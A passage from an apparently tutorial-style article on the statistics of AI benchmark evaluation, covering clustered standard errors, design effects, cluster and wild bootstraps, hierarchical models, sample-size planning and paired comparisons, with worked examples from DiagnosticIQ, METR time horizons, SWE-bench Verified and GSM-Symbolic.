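Project sizes are extremely uneven in SWE-bench Verified. Its projects average 42 tasks each, but 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, a web framework, and only one comes from Flask. Weighting each project by its number of tasks raises the average to 129, of which Django contributes 107. Qiu found that 3.4% of the variance is between projects, which gives a design effect of 5.4 with the weighted average, compared with 2.4 with the plain average. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is then 5.2 percentage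 points instead of 3.5. Miller's formula accounts for uneven sizes automatically, because a cluster of m items has m(m − 1) cross-terms. All of these uncertainty estimates are rough, however, because there are only 12 projects and one supplies nearly half the tasks.

### DiagnosticIQ: the wrong kind of intraclass correlation

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines clustering in its own benchmark more thoroughly than most benchmark papers do. The benchmark tests whether a language model can recommend repairs for industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. It is built from 118 rules, written by engineers, that raise an alert when sensor readings meet certain conditions.

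A program turns each rule into many questions. A rule of the form "(condition 1 or condition 2) and condition 3" yields two scenarios, one with conditions 1 and 3 and one with conditions 2 and 3. The program then combines the scenarios with the rule's correct actions, wrong actions borrowed from other rules, and ten question templates to produce 6,690 questions. The analysis of clustering uses the 5,180 questions (about 44 per rule) in which the model has to select the right action.

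De Silva and colleagues report an average ρ of 0.896 across 30 models, ranging from 0.872 to 0.914. That gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. If this is right, the 5,180 questions provide only slightly more information than one question per rule would.

De Silva and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals from one accuracy figure per rule, with the rule as the unit of analysis. These intervals extend 4.14 points to either side on average, compared with 1.28 points when every question is treated as independent. That makes them 3.2 times as wide, whereas a design effect of 40 should have made them √40, or about 6.3, times as wide. The researchers mention the discrepancy and call the formula's answer a looser bound.

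The formula estimates the same uncertainty as the rule-level intervals, not a bound on it, so the two should roughly agree. The published figures are detailed enough to show which one is inaccurate.

A typical model's accuracy varies across rules with a standard deviation of 0.222, or a variance of 0.049. De Silva and colleagues use the example of a model with 75% accuracy, for which a single right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.1875. Chance variation in an average of 44 questions accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.049, which leaves 0.046 between rules. The correlation between two questions on the same rule is therefore 0.046/0.1875, or about 0.25. This gives a design effect between 11 and 12 and an effective sample size of roughly 450, so the intervals should be 3.4 times as wide as the naive ones.

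Many of the models scored below 75%. At 60% accuracy, the same calculation gives a ρ of 0.19, an effective sample size of about 570 and a ratio of 3.0. The measured ratio of 3.2 lies between the ratios calculated at 60% and 75% accuracy.

A correlation of 0.896 between single questions would also require accuracy to vary much more between rules than it did. At 75% overall accuracy, the standard deviation of accuracy between rules would have to be 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.43, which occurs when a model gets each rule either entirely right or entirely wrong. De Silva and colleagues found that only 7.3% of combinations of a rule and a model were entirely right or entirely wrong. On average, 31% of the rules had accuracies between 40% and 60%.

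So what is the 0.896? It looks like the reliability of a rule's average, which is the share of the variance in the *averages* that reflects real differences between rules:

reliability = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

From the figures above, it should be about 0.046/0.049, or 0.93, at 75% accuracy and 0.91 at 60%. Unequal numbers of questions per rule would reduce it a little further. The paper correctly defines ρ as the between-rule variance divided by the sum of the between-rule and within-rule variances. But if the calculation used the within-rule variance of a rule's average instead of that of a single question, the result would be about 0.9. This is an inference from the published numbers, which are hard to reconcile otherwise.

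Other analysts could easily make this mistake, because statisticians call both quantities "intraclass correlation" and software often prints both, sometimes as ICC(1) and ICC(k). Reliability rises with the number of items, even when individual items are only weakly related. With a ρ of 0.1 and 44 questions per rule, reliability is 0.83. Anyone who puts reliability into the design effect formula in place of ρ will conclude that almost any benchmark with large clusters has an effective sample size close to its number of clusters.

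The error makes DiagnosticIQ look less informative than it is, although 450 is still less than a tenth of 5,180. It doesn't affect the rule-level intervals or significance tests, which don't use ρ. De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models with a paired test, which uses the differences between their scores. The p-value was 0.15 with questions as the unit and 0.51 with rules as the unit.

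### The cluster bootstrap

De Silva and colleagues also ranked the models by Elo rating, a system from chess based on which model wins each head-to-head comparison. The leader's 95% interval ran from 1711 to 1742 and the runner-up's from 1684 to 1714, so the two barely overlapped. They warn that this does not show that the models differ, because the intervals came from resampling questions rather than rules.

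They used the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, with replacement, so some observations can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a 95% confidence interval.

If the analyst draws single questions, each new sample splits up the questions from one rule, so the correlation between them doesn't affect the result. The interval is then a naive interval, however many samples the analyst draws. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws whole clusters and keeps every question in each one, so a rule drawn twice contributes all its questions twice.

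The toy reading test is small enough to resample by hand. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three passages with replacement. Drawing A, A and C gives a score of 75%, and drawing C three times gives 25%. The standard deviation of all 27 scores is 18.0 points, the same as Miller's formula gives. With clusters of unequal size, the two would match only approximately. The middle 95% of the scores runs from 25% to 100%, so it seems we can learn little from three passages.

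The bootstrap therefore adds nothing for a simple average, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Medians, Elo ratings and points on a fitted curve are complicated enough to justify using it.

When clusters contain smaller clusters, analysts often use a nested bootstrap. They resample passages, then questions within each chosen passage, and then the model's answers if it answered each question several times. This tends to overstate the standard error somewhat. The passage averages already differ partly because of chance in which questions each passage has, and resampling the questions adds that variation again. In the toy test, this second stage raises the standard error from 18.0 to 20.7 points.

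An analyst can also skip a stage to support a different claim. Keeping the three passages fixed and drawing only questions gives a standard error of 10.2 points, which suits a claim about other questions on those same passages.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a nested bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of its time horizons, which are some of the most widely quoted numbers in AI forecasting. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The suite behind METR's published measurements up to May 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. They are grouped into 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

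A time horizon is not an average, so Miller's formula doesn't apply directly. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, it fits a curve for each model that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time, and then finds where the curve crosses 50%. The fit treats a model's attempts at all the tasks as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the curves are not necessarily wrong as a result. Correlation mostly affects how far to trust an estimate like this one, and METR handles that separately, by resampling:

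1. Draw families with replacement.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, draw among the model's attempts, of which there are typically eight.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the new time horizon.

The weights in the last step prevent large families from dominating the curve. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For an ordinary average, that would be the most efficient weight if ρ within that family were 0.2. Weighting alone does not make a confidence interval account for correlation within families, so METR still has to resample the families. One run of the full analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals, according to a separate note by METR (2026) on the limitations of time horizons.

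The intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and they are even wider for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, so if a bootstrap sample leaves out the families with long tasks that the model failed, little evidence remains to limit the estimate, and it can rise sharply. In January 2026 METR (2026) announced that it had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals. METR still warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

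A handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from the machine-learning tasks that METR's suite takes from another benchmark, RE-Bench. These tasks mostly involve optimizing something, and on one of them the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

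The task family may also be too small a cluster. The RE-Bench tasks in METR's comparison have separate family names, so the bootstrap draws them independently. If models that do well on one optimization task tend to do well on all of them, for reasons that task length doesn't capture, the intervals are still somewhat too narrow. The nested procedure makes them too wide, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

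Nguyen and Fithian instead build the dependence into the statistical model. They model a task's difficulty as the sum of a term that depends on how long the task takes a human, a term shared by all tasks in the same family, and a term specific to the task. They also allow an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task to be correlated. Such a model can use the data more efficiently than resampling, provided its assumptions about the form of the family effects are roughly right.

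A bootstrap doesn't reflect uncertainty in anything it holds fixed. METR's procedure treats the human time for each task as known, although METR estimates that a single person's time has only an 80% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the intervals widened by 14%, a modest increase for intervals that already span a factor of four or more.

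### Software

Miller derives the clustered standard error as a special case of regression with only a constant on the right-hand side, so any regression package that offers clustered standard errors can compute it. The analyst regresses the item scores on a constant and specifies the column of cluster labels. Statsmodels in Python, sandwich in R, and Stata all have this option. They usually also multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), which raises the toy test's standard error from 18.0 points to 22.0, the same as analysis of variance gives.

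Evaluation frameworks are starting to account for correlated data. In 2024, Miller credited Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, with computing the naive standard error correctly. Inspect's standard error function now also accepts the name of a metadata field that identifies the clusters. When a model answers each question several times, Inspect averages the scores for each question before it calculates the standard error, as Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends. METR has published its analysis code for nested resampling.

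Inspect reports the naive standard error unless the user names a cluster field, which the dataset must contain. Benchmark authors can create this field with almost no extra work if they save each item's source passage, template or repository when they generate the data.

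## When there are few independent sources: corrections and planning

Miller's formula and the cluster bootstrap estimate how much clusters differ by comparing the clusters in the data. DROP's 588 passages are plenty for that, but with ten templates, or the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, both methods tend to give a standard error that is too small. An analyst who has clustered correctly can therefore still be overconfident.

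### Why the usual methods fall short

The formula measures how far each cluster lies from the sample's average, because the population's average is unknown. The clusters helped determine the sample's average, so they lie closer to it than to the population's. With G equal clusters, the estimated variance is therefore, on average, only (G − 1)/G of the true variance. In the three-passage reading test, correcting for this raised the standard error from 18.0 to 22.0 points. The cluster bootstrap has the same bias.

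Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Three passages can have similar scores by luck, which makes the interval narrow and likely to miss the true value. Luck can also make the interval too wide, but that doesn't fully compensate for the misses. The usual cutoff of 1.96 doesn't account for this noise because it is meant for a standard error that is known exactly.

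The table shows the resulting coverage for clusters of equal size whose averages follow a normal curve.

| Clusters | Coverage of Miller's formula ± 1.96 | Coverage after the G/(G − 1) correction | Cutoff that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 2.01 |

Real data often fall short of these favourable conditions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that with five to thirty clusters, standard tests can reject true null hypotheses too often.

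### t cutoffs and the CR2 correction

The simplest remedy, shown in the table's last column, is to apply the G/(G − 1) correction and take the cutoff from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for noise in the standard error. For the three-passage test, the interval becomes 67% ± 95 points. This is too wide to be useful, but it correctly reflects how little we can learn about passages in general from only three.

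The t cutoff works less well when clusters differ greatly in size. Django supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so it pulls the sample average strongly towards its own. The 12/11 correction applied to every project is far too small for Django.

The CR2 correction, which Bell and McCaffrey introduced in 2002, adjusts each cluster separately. For a simple average, the analyst adds up the deviations in a cluster, squares the sum, and divides by 1 − m/n, where m is the cluster's size and n is the total number of items. This multiplies Django's contribution by 1.86 and the contribution of Flask, which has one task, by 1.002. When all clusters are the same size, CR2 reduces to the usual correction factor of G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters.

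CR2 is meant for clustered data, but it is exactly unbiased only if the items are independent. Suppose that projects differ by random amounts unrelated to their size. For SWE-bench Verified's project sizes, Miller's formula then captures on average only 46% of the variance between projects, and CR2 captures 72%. The standard error from CR2 is therefore still about 15% too small.

Analysts usually combine CR2 with a t cutoff whose degrees of freedom also reflect the uneven project sizes. For SWE-bench Verified, the standard calculation gives 3.3 degrees of freedom rather than 11, which raises the cutoff from 2.2 to about 3.0. In effect, the benchmark provides only slightly more information about how projects vary than four projects of equal size would.

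### The wild cluster bootstrap

The ordinary cluster bootstrap resamples clusters. The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues proposed for regressions with few clusters, keeps every cluster and randomly reverses the signs of its deviations. To test whether a model's accuracy is 50%, for example, the analyst does the following:

1. Subtract 50% from every item score.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster, and on tails reverse the sign of all its deviations together.
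3. Calculate the t-statistic (the average deviation divided by its clustered standard error) for the altered data.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the true accuracy is 50% and deviations are symmetric, each cluster was equally likely to fall above or below 50% by a given amount. Reversing all of a cluster's deviations together preserves the correlation inside it. The method also compares the real t-statistic with others computed from the same number of clusters, so the same bias and noise affect all of them. To get a confidence interval, the analyst repeats the test for other accuracies and keeps those the test doesn't reject.

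Suppose a model scores 90%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 40% on six templates with equal numbers of problems. The average is 70%. Miller's standard error is 6.7 points, so testing against 50% accuracy with the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.003. The t-test gives 0.041. The wild cluster bootstrap gives 6/64, or 0.094, because six of the 64 possible sign patterns produce an average at least 20 points from 50%.

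The last of these is probably too cautious. Reversing every sign at once leaves the size of the t-statistic unchanged, so six clusters provide only 32 distinct comparisons, and the p-value must be a multiple of 1/32. With five clusters the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, so a 5% test can never reject. Some software avoids this limit by drawing each cluster's multiplier from six possible values instead of two. It is reasonable to call the evidence against 50% borderline, but a p-value of 0.003 is not credible with six templates.

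The wild cluster bootstrap can also fail badly when only a few clusters receive the treatment, as in a study that adds a hint to two passages out of twenty. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) is a practical guide for economists to choosing a method.

### Small benchmarks, with and without clusters

The normal approximation can fail even when the items are independent. If a model answers all 15 problems in a mathematics competition correctly, the naive standard error of its accuracy is zero, which would imply that it never makes a mistake. The ordinary bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample contains 15 correct answers.

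In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation, miss the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each, and repeated this for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was much larger on the smaller benchmarks.

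They recommend two simple alternatives for independent items. The first, the Wilson interval, includes every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. It calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed score, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the score is perfect. For 15 correct answers out of 15, it runs from 80% to 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. It runs from 79% to 99.8% for the same score.

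Neither allows for clustering. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which θ is the model's overall accuracy and each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. A second parameter, d, determines how tightly the clusters' accuracies gather around θ. In the terms used here, ρ = 1/(1 + d). The calculation is short:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions, which describe what is plausible before seeing the data.
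2. Weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in each cluster.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights, and take the middle 95% as the interval.

In their simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage with Miller's clustered standard error was too low on small benchmarks.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. In the main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies and correlations from the Bayesian method's own prior. A Bayesian interval must have the right average coverage under those conditions, apart from numerical error. In later, more informative checks, they drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, and coverage remained close to ideal. They also compared their method with Miller's formula without a t cutoff, CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap,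 so the simulations don't show whether those corrections would have been enough.

The checks varied θ but not the distribution of d, which matters to anyone reusing the code. The prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1, so ρ is below 0.1 in only about one draw in 8,000. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where ρ is near 0.03, practically none of the 10,000 draws would be close to the true ρ. The interval would then depend on a handful of draws in which ρ is too high. One way to fix this is to draw ρ uniformly between 0 and 1, set d to (1 − ρ)/ρ, and take many more draws.

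### Hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues' method is a simple hierarchical model, which describes how items vary within clusters and how clusters vary around an overall level. A common version for right-or-wrong items works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of solving an item = overall level + deviation of its cluster

The analyst assumes the deviations follow a normal curve and estimates its width from the data. They can add further terms to the model for the subject, the prompt or the system under test.

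A hierarchical model also improves the estimate for each cluster through partial pooling, which moves noisier cluster scores further towards the overall average. For equal-sized clusters and ordinary averages, the share of a cluster's deviation from the overall average that remains is equal to the reliability of the cluster's average (the formula in the discussion of DiagnosticIQ). That share is 0.71 in the three-passage test, so the passage where the model got everything right moves from 100% to 90%, and the worst passage moves from 25% to 37%.

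Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a Bayesian framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend it especially for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. The accompanying software reads Inspect's logs. Users have to choose prior distributions and check that the fitting algorithm has converged, which is more work than computing a standard error.

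Partial pooling can't create information about clusters that nobody sampled. If an analyst has one model's scores on three passages, a hierarchical model has no more data on how passages vary than Miller's formula does. The prior for the width of the curve makes up for the missing data. The interval for the overall score can depend heavily on that prior, so it makes sense to report the interval under at least two plausible priors. Partial pooling helps more when an evaluator has tested many models on the same items, because the models' answers together show how much the items vary.

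*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report announced by NIST, fits mixed models (also called hierarchical models) to data of that kind, using the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of accuracy to simple averages, but narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions. NIST notes that this precision depends on additional assumptions, which the models provide some ways to check. A random effect for each question doesn't account for correlation between questions that share a passage, so the analyst needs to add a term for the passage.

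Leaving out a term can make a mixed model overconfident. A possible example is in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares comments by human and AI reviewers on papers from Nature-family journals. When the researchers averaged factual correctness over the comments on each paper and compared the averages, the difference between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046. A mixed model of the individual comments gave a p-value below 0.001.

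The researchers attribute the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power, and they may be right. But their model lets papers differ only in how correct the comments on them are overall, so it assumes that the gap between two reviewers is the same for every paper on the log-odds scale. If the gap varies, several comments on one paper partly repeat the same evidence about the gap, but the model counts them as independent. A model that also let the gap vary by paper would help to show whether the difference comes from greater power or from this overcounting.

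### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

All the corrections that use only the evaluated items fail when there are too few clusters, and a single cluster gives them no between-cluster variation to measure. Qiu tested the alternative of estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the naive interval. Qiu also measured how much precision a benchmark loses when its items come from fewer sources.

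For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt each problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew benchmarks of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, used 16 attempts per problem, and recorded the average success rate. Only the number of templates changed. Qiu could then count how often each interval contained the score on the whole pool of problems.

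| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of naive 95% interval | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. With ten templates, a naive "95%" interval contained the true value only about half the time.

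The template bootstrap did much better, but with ten templates its coverage was still too low, by about as much as theory predicts. The templates were split 4, 3 and 3 across the difficulty levels. Resampling within levels makes the estimated variance about 30% too small on average and leaves about seven degrees of freedom, which together imply coverage of about 85%.

To test whether earlier data could do better, Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 from templates based on 15 of the original GSM8K questions, then applied it to templates based on the other 85. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the naive standard error should be multiplied by 2.77. This correction raised a typical standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2, and increased coverage to 93%.

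For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from the existing public results of 129 systems and simulated 40-task evaluations. The median ρ was 0.034, less than a twentieth of the value for GSM-Symbolic. Choosing 40 tasks at random from all 500 gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while choosing 20 tasks from each of two random projects gave 9.0 points. The ratio of the second standard deviation to the first was 1.25 for the median system, so 40 tasks from two projects give about the same precision as 40/1.25², or 26, random tasks.

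Using ten randomly chosen systems, Qiu predicted this ratio for the other 119:

| Projects × tasks from each | Predicted ratio to 40 random tasks | Measured ratio | Coverage of project bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0% |

The bootstrap cannot work in the last row, because resampling one project always returns the same project and the interval has no width. When Qiu widened the naive interval using the borrowed ρ, coverage was 94% to 95% on the concentrated designs, including the one with a single project. Three earlier systems were nearly as good as ten for predicting the ratio.

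These results are for a typical system, but the correlation ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. With 20 tasks per project, the standard error would be 6% larger than the naive one at the low end of that range and 55% larger at the high end. A developer can plan with the borrowed value and then check it against the new system's own results. Qiu's tests don't show that a ρ measured on one model's mathematics answers would suit another model.

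### Why the size of the pool matters

The simple design effect was less accurate at predicting how much precision a layout would lose. On GSM-Symbolic, it predicted that scores from ten templates would be 2.77 times as spread out as scores from 100, but the actual ratio on the held-out data was 3.52.

The discrepancy came from the benchmark with 100 templates. Drawing one problem from each of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, including 30 of the 40 held-out templates at the hardest level. Once 30 of 40 templates are in the sample, only the other ten are left to chance, so the draw varies less than the usual formula assumes. For t sources out of T, with V items from each source's N, the variance without separate difficulty levels is roughly:

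variance = (1 − t/T) × (variance between sources)/t + (1 − V/N) × (variance within sources)/(tV) + (variance between attempts)/(tV)

When Qiu applied this formula to each difficulty level and combined the results, the predicted ratio rose to 3.49, almost exactly the measured value. Predictions for individual divisions of the data were less accurate, with errors from −13% to +16%. On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the finite-pool terms made the predicted ratios 25% to 35% too high.

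The same terms explain why taking five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly *more* precise than choosing 40 tasks at random. Only ten projects had at least five tasks, so eight of them were most of the pool. A random draw of 40 tasks also lets the share from each project vary by chance.

The finite-pool terms belong in an estimate for the existing pool, like Qiu's. For a claim about Python projects in general, the first term should not be reduced.

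For a similar reason, Qiu widened the naive interval on GSM-Symbolic by a factor of 2.77 rather than 3.49. The 3.49 figure is relative to a benchmark that had already gained precision by using up its pool, and the naive standard error does not include that gain.

### Where borrowing fails

The method did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The estimated ρ had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which 15 questions were used. After the correction, coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Using 24 questions instead of 15 raised coverage to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with ten.

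Qiu suggests two explanations. Sixteen attempts yield only one all-or-nothing result per problem, so a small pilot provides little information about differences between templates. The finite-pool terms may also matter more for pass@16, for which Qiu had no version of the longer formula. Qiu recommends describing such intervals as uncalibrated.

A wider interval can't correct bias either. In the SWE-bench simulations, every eligible project had the same chance of selection, so Django got too little weight and the scores were 3 to 4 points too low on average. Qiu then adjusted the scores to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty. This removed most of the bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every layout, lower than for 40 random tasks.

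The danger with MATH-500 was different, because the formula fitted well for the wrong reason. Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated benchmark took every problem from 12 combinations, treating the combinations as clusters gave a ρ of 0.40. This predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times the baseline, while the measured one was 2.87 times the baseline. The correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

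MATH-500 scores varied between draws because some draws contained harder problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same in every draw, the naive interval's coverage was 99%. The design effect describes any grouping that explains variance, so a good fit can't show that items share a source or that MATH-500 contains hidden families of near-identical problems.

Difficulty accounts for much of the clustering in SWE-bench Verified too. After Qiu removed differences in task difficulty, the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

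### How many items a study needs

An evaluator who has an estimate of ρ can use it before collecting any data. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. To have 80% power in a 5% test of one model's score against a fixed value, a study needs about

n = D × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

items, where D is the design effect, σ² is the variance of a single score and δ is the difference to detect. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

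Suppose a developer advertises 74% accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. If the problems are independent, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.21/0.04², or about 1,030, to detect the difference. At ρ = 0.3 and ten problems per template, D is 3.7, so the evaluator needs about 3,810 problems from 381 templates. With two problems per template, the evaluator needs about 1,340 problems from 670 templates.

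If only 100 templates exist, no number of problems will be enough, because the effective sample size can't exceed 333. The smallest gap such a study can detect with 80% power is about 7 points. With few clusters, the evaluator should also replace 1.96 and 0.84 with the corresponding t values. For 12 equal clusters, this raises the required effective sample size by about a fifth.

Qiu works through a similar problem for GSM-Symbolic, where an evaluator can run 100 problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so 50 templates with two problems each are enough. If only 20 templates were available, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by just 2%.

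To estimate the correlation needed for planning, Qiu recommends using earlier systems' results when they exist, or a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With only six source questions, the prediction errors on GSM-Symbolic ranged from −38% to +20%. The 15-question pilot required 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate for many models.

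### How many items to take from each source

More templates always give more precision per problem, but a new template takes an author's time, while another problem from an old one costs almost nothing. If each source costs C and each item costs c, then G sources with m items each cost G(C + mc). The variance of the score is (σ²/G) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Multiplying the two cancels G and leaves

σ² × (C + mc) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

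A larger m increases the part of this product that contains mcρ and reduces the part that contains C(1 − ρ)/m. The product is smallest when the two are equal:

best m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

| Cost of a source ÷ cost of an item | Best m at ρ = 0.74 | Best m at ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, so 1 | 5.7, so 6 |
| 10 | 1.9, so 2 | 18 |
| 100 | 5.9, so 6 | 57 |

At ρ = 0.74, as on GSM-Symbolic, making many problems from one template is rarely worthwhile. If a template costs ten times as much as a problem, a benchmark with ten problems per template costs 47% more than an equally precise one with two. At ρ = 0.03, roughly the value for SWE-bench Verified, it is worth taking many tasks from a project once it is set up. The exact number matters little, since at the same cost ratio, taking 9 or 36 tasks per project instead of 18 costs only about 11% more for the same precision.

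These figures assume a large pool of possible sources, but SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, and they are already set up. For someone choosing 40 of its tasks to estimate the full score, the sensible plan is to treat the projects as strata and draw from each in proportion to its size, which means about 18 tasks from Django. This avoids the bias in Qiu's equal-probability draws.

The formula also ignores the extra uncertainty that comes from having few clusters. At ρ = 0.03 and a cost ratio of 100, it gives only nine projects for a 500-task benchmark. With nine projects, an analyst without a borrowed ρ needs a t cutoff of 2.31, which makes the interval 18% wider than the formula assumes, so more projects with fewer tasks from each would be better.

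## Comparing two models on the same items

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, and the models usually answer the same items. An unusually hard set of items then lowers both scores, so much of the luck in which items the author wrote cancels when we subtract one score from the other. An analyst can take advantage of this by working with the paired difference d, which is model A's score on an item minus model B's score on the same item. Its variance is

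Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is usually positive because models tend to succeed on the same items. If the two models' item scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. In 40 comparisons between open models on four benchmarks, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, close to what this formula predicts. (Miller gives an example in which r = 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

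Pairing usually shrinks the standard error, while clustering usually enlarges it. An analyst who ignores both makes two mistakes in opposite directions, and the result can be too large or too small. Miller corrects both by applying the clustered formula to the differences:

paired clustered SE = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of d − d̄ within the cluster)²]

### One lead, four standard errors

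Suppose three models, A, B and C, take a reading test with six passages and four questions on each. B and C never correctly answer a question that A gets wrong.

| Passage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 12 |

A leads both B and C by 4 questions out of 24, or 16.7 percentage points. Its lead over B comes from three passages, and its lead over C comes entirely from one.

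The naive standard errors are 9.6 points for A and 10.2 for B or C, so the unpaired standard error of the lead is √(9.6² + 10.2²), or 14.0 points. In the paired comparison, d is 1 on four questions and 0 on the other twenty. Its variance is 1/6 − 1/36 = 5/36, so the paired standard error is √(5/36 ÷ 24), or 7.6 points.

The paired clustered standard error uses A's lead on each passage, which averages 4/6 of a question against each of B and C. A's leads over B are 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0. Their squared deviations from 4/6 sum to 3.33, so the standard error is √3.33/24, which is again 7.6 points. A's leads over C are 4 and then five zeros. Their squared deviations sum to 13.33, so the standard error is √13.33/24, or 15.2 points.

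| Standard error of the lead | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, naive | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Unpaired, clustered | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Paired, naive | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Paired, clustered | 7.6 | 15.2 |

Only the paired clustered analysis distinguishes the two comparisons. The unpaired naive figure is almost twice too large for B and slightly too small for C. Pairing without clustering gives the right answer for B but half the right answer for C, and it would call both leads significant. (With only six passages, neither lead would survive the corrections for few clusters.)

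### The correlation that matters is between the differences

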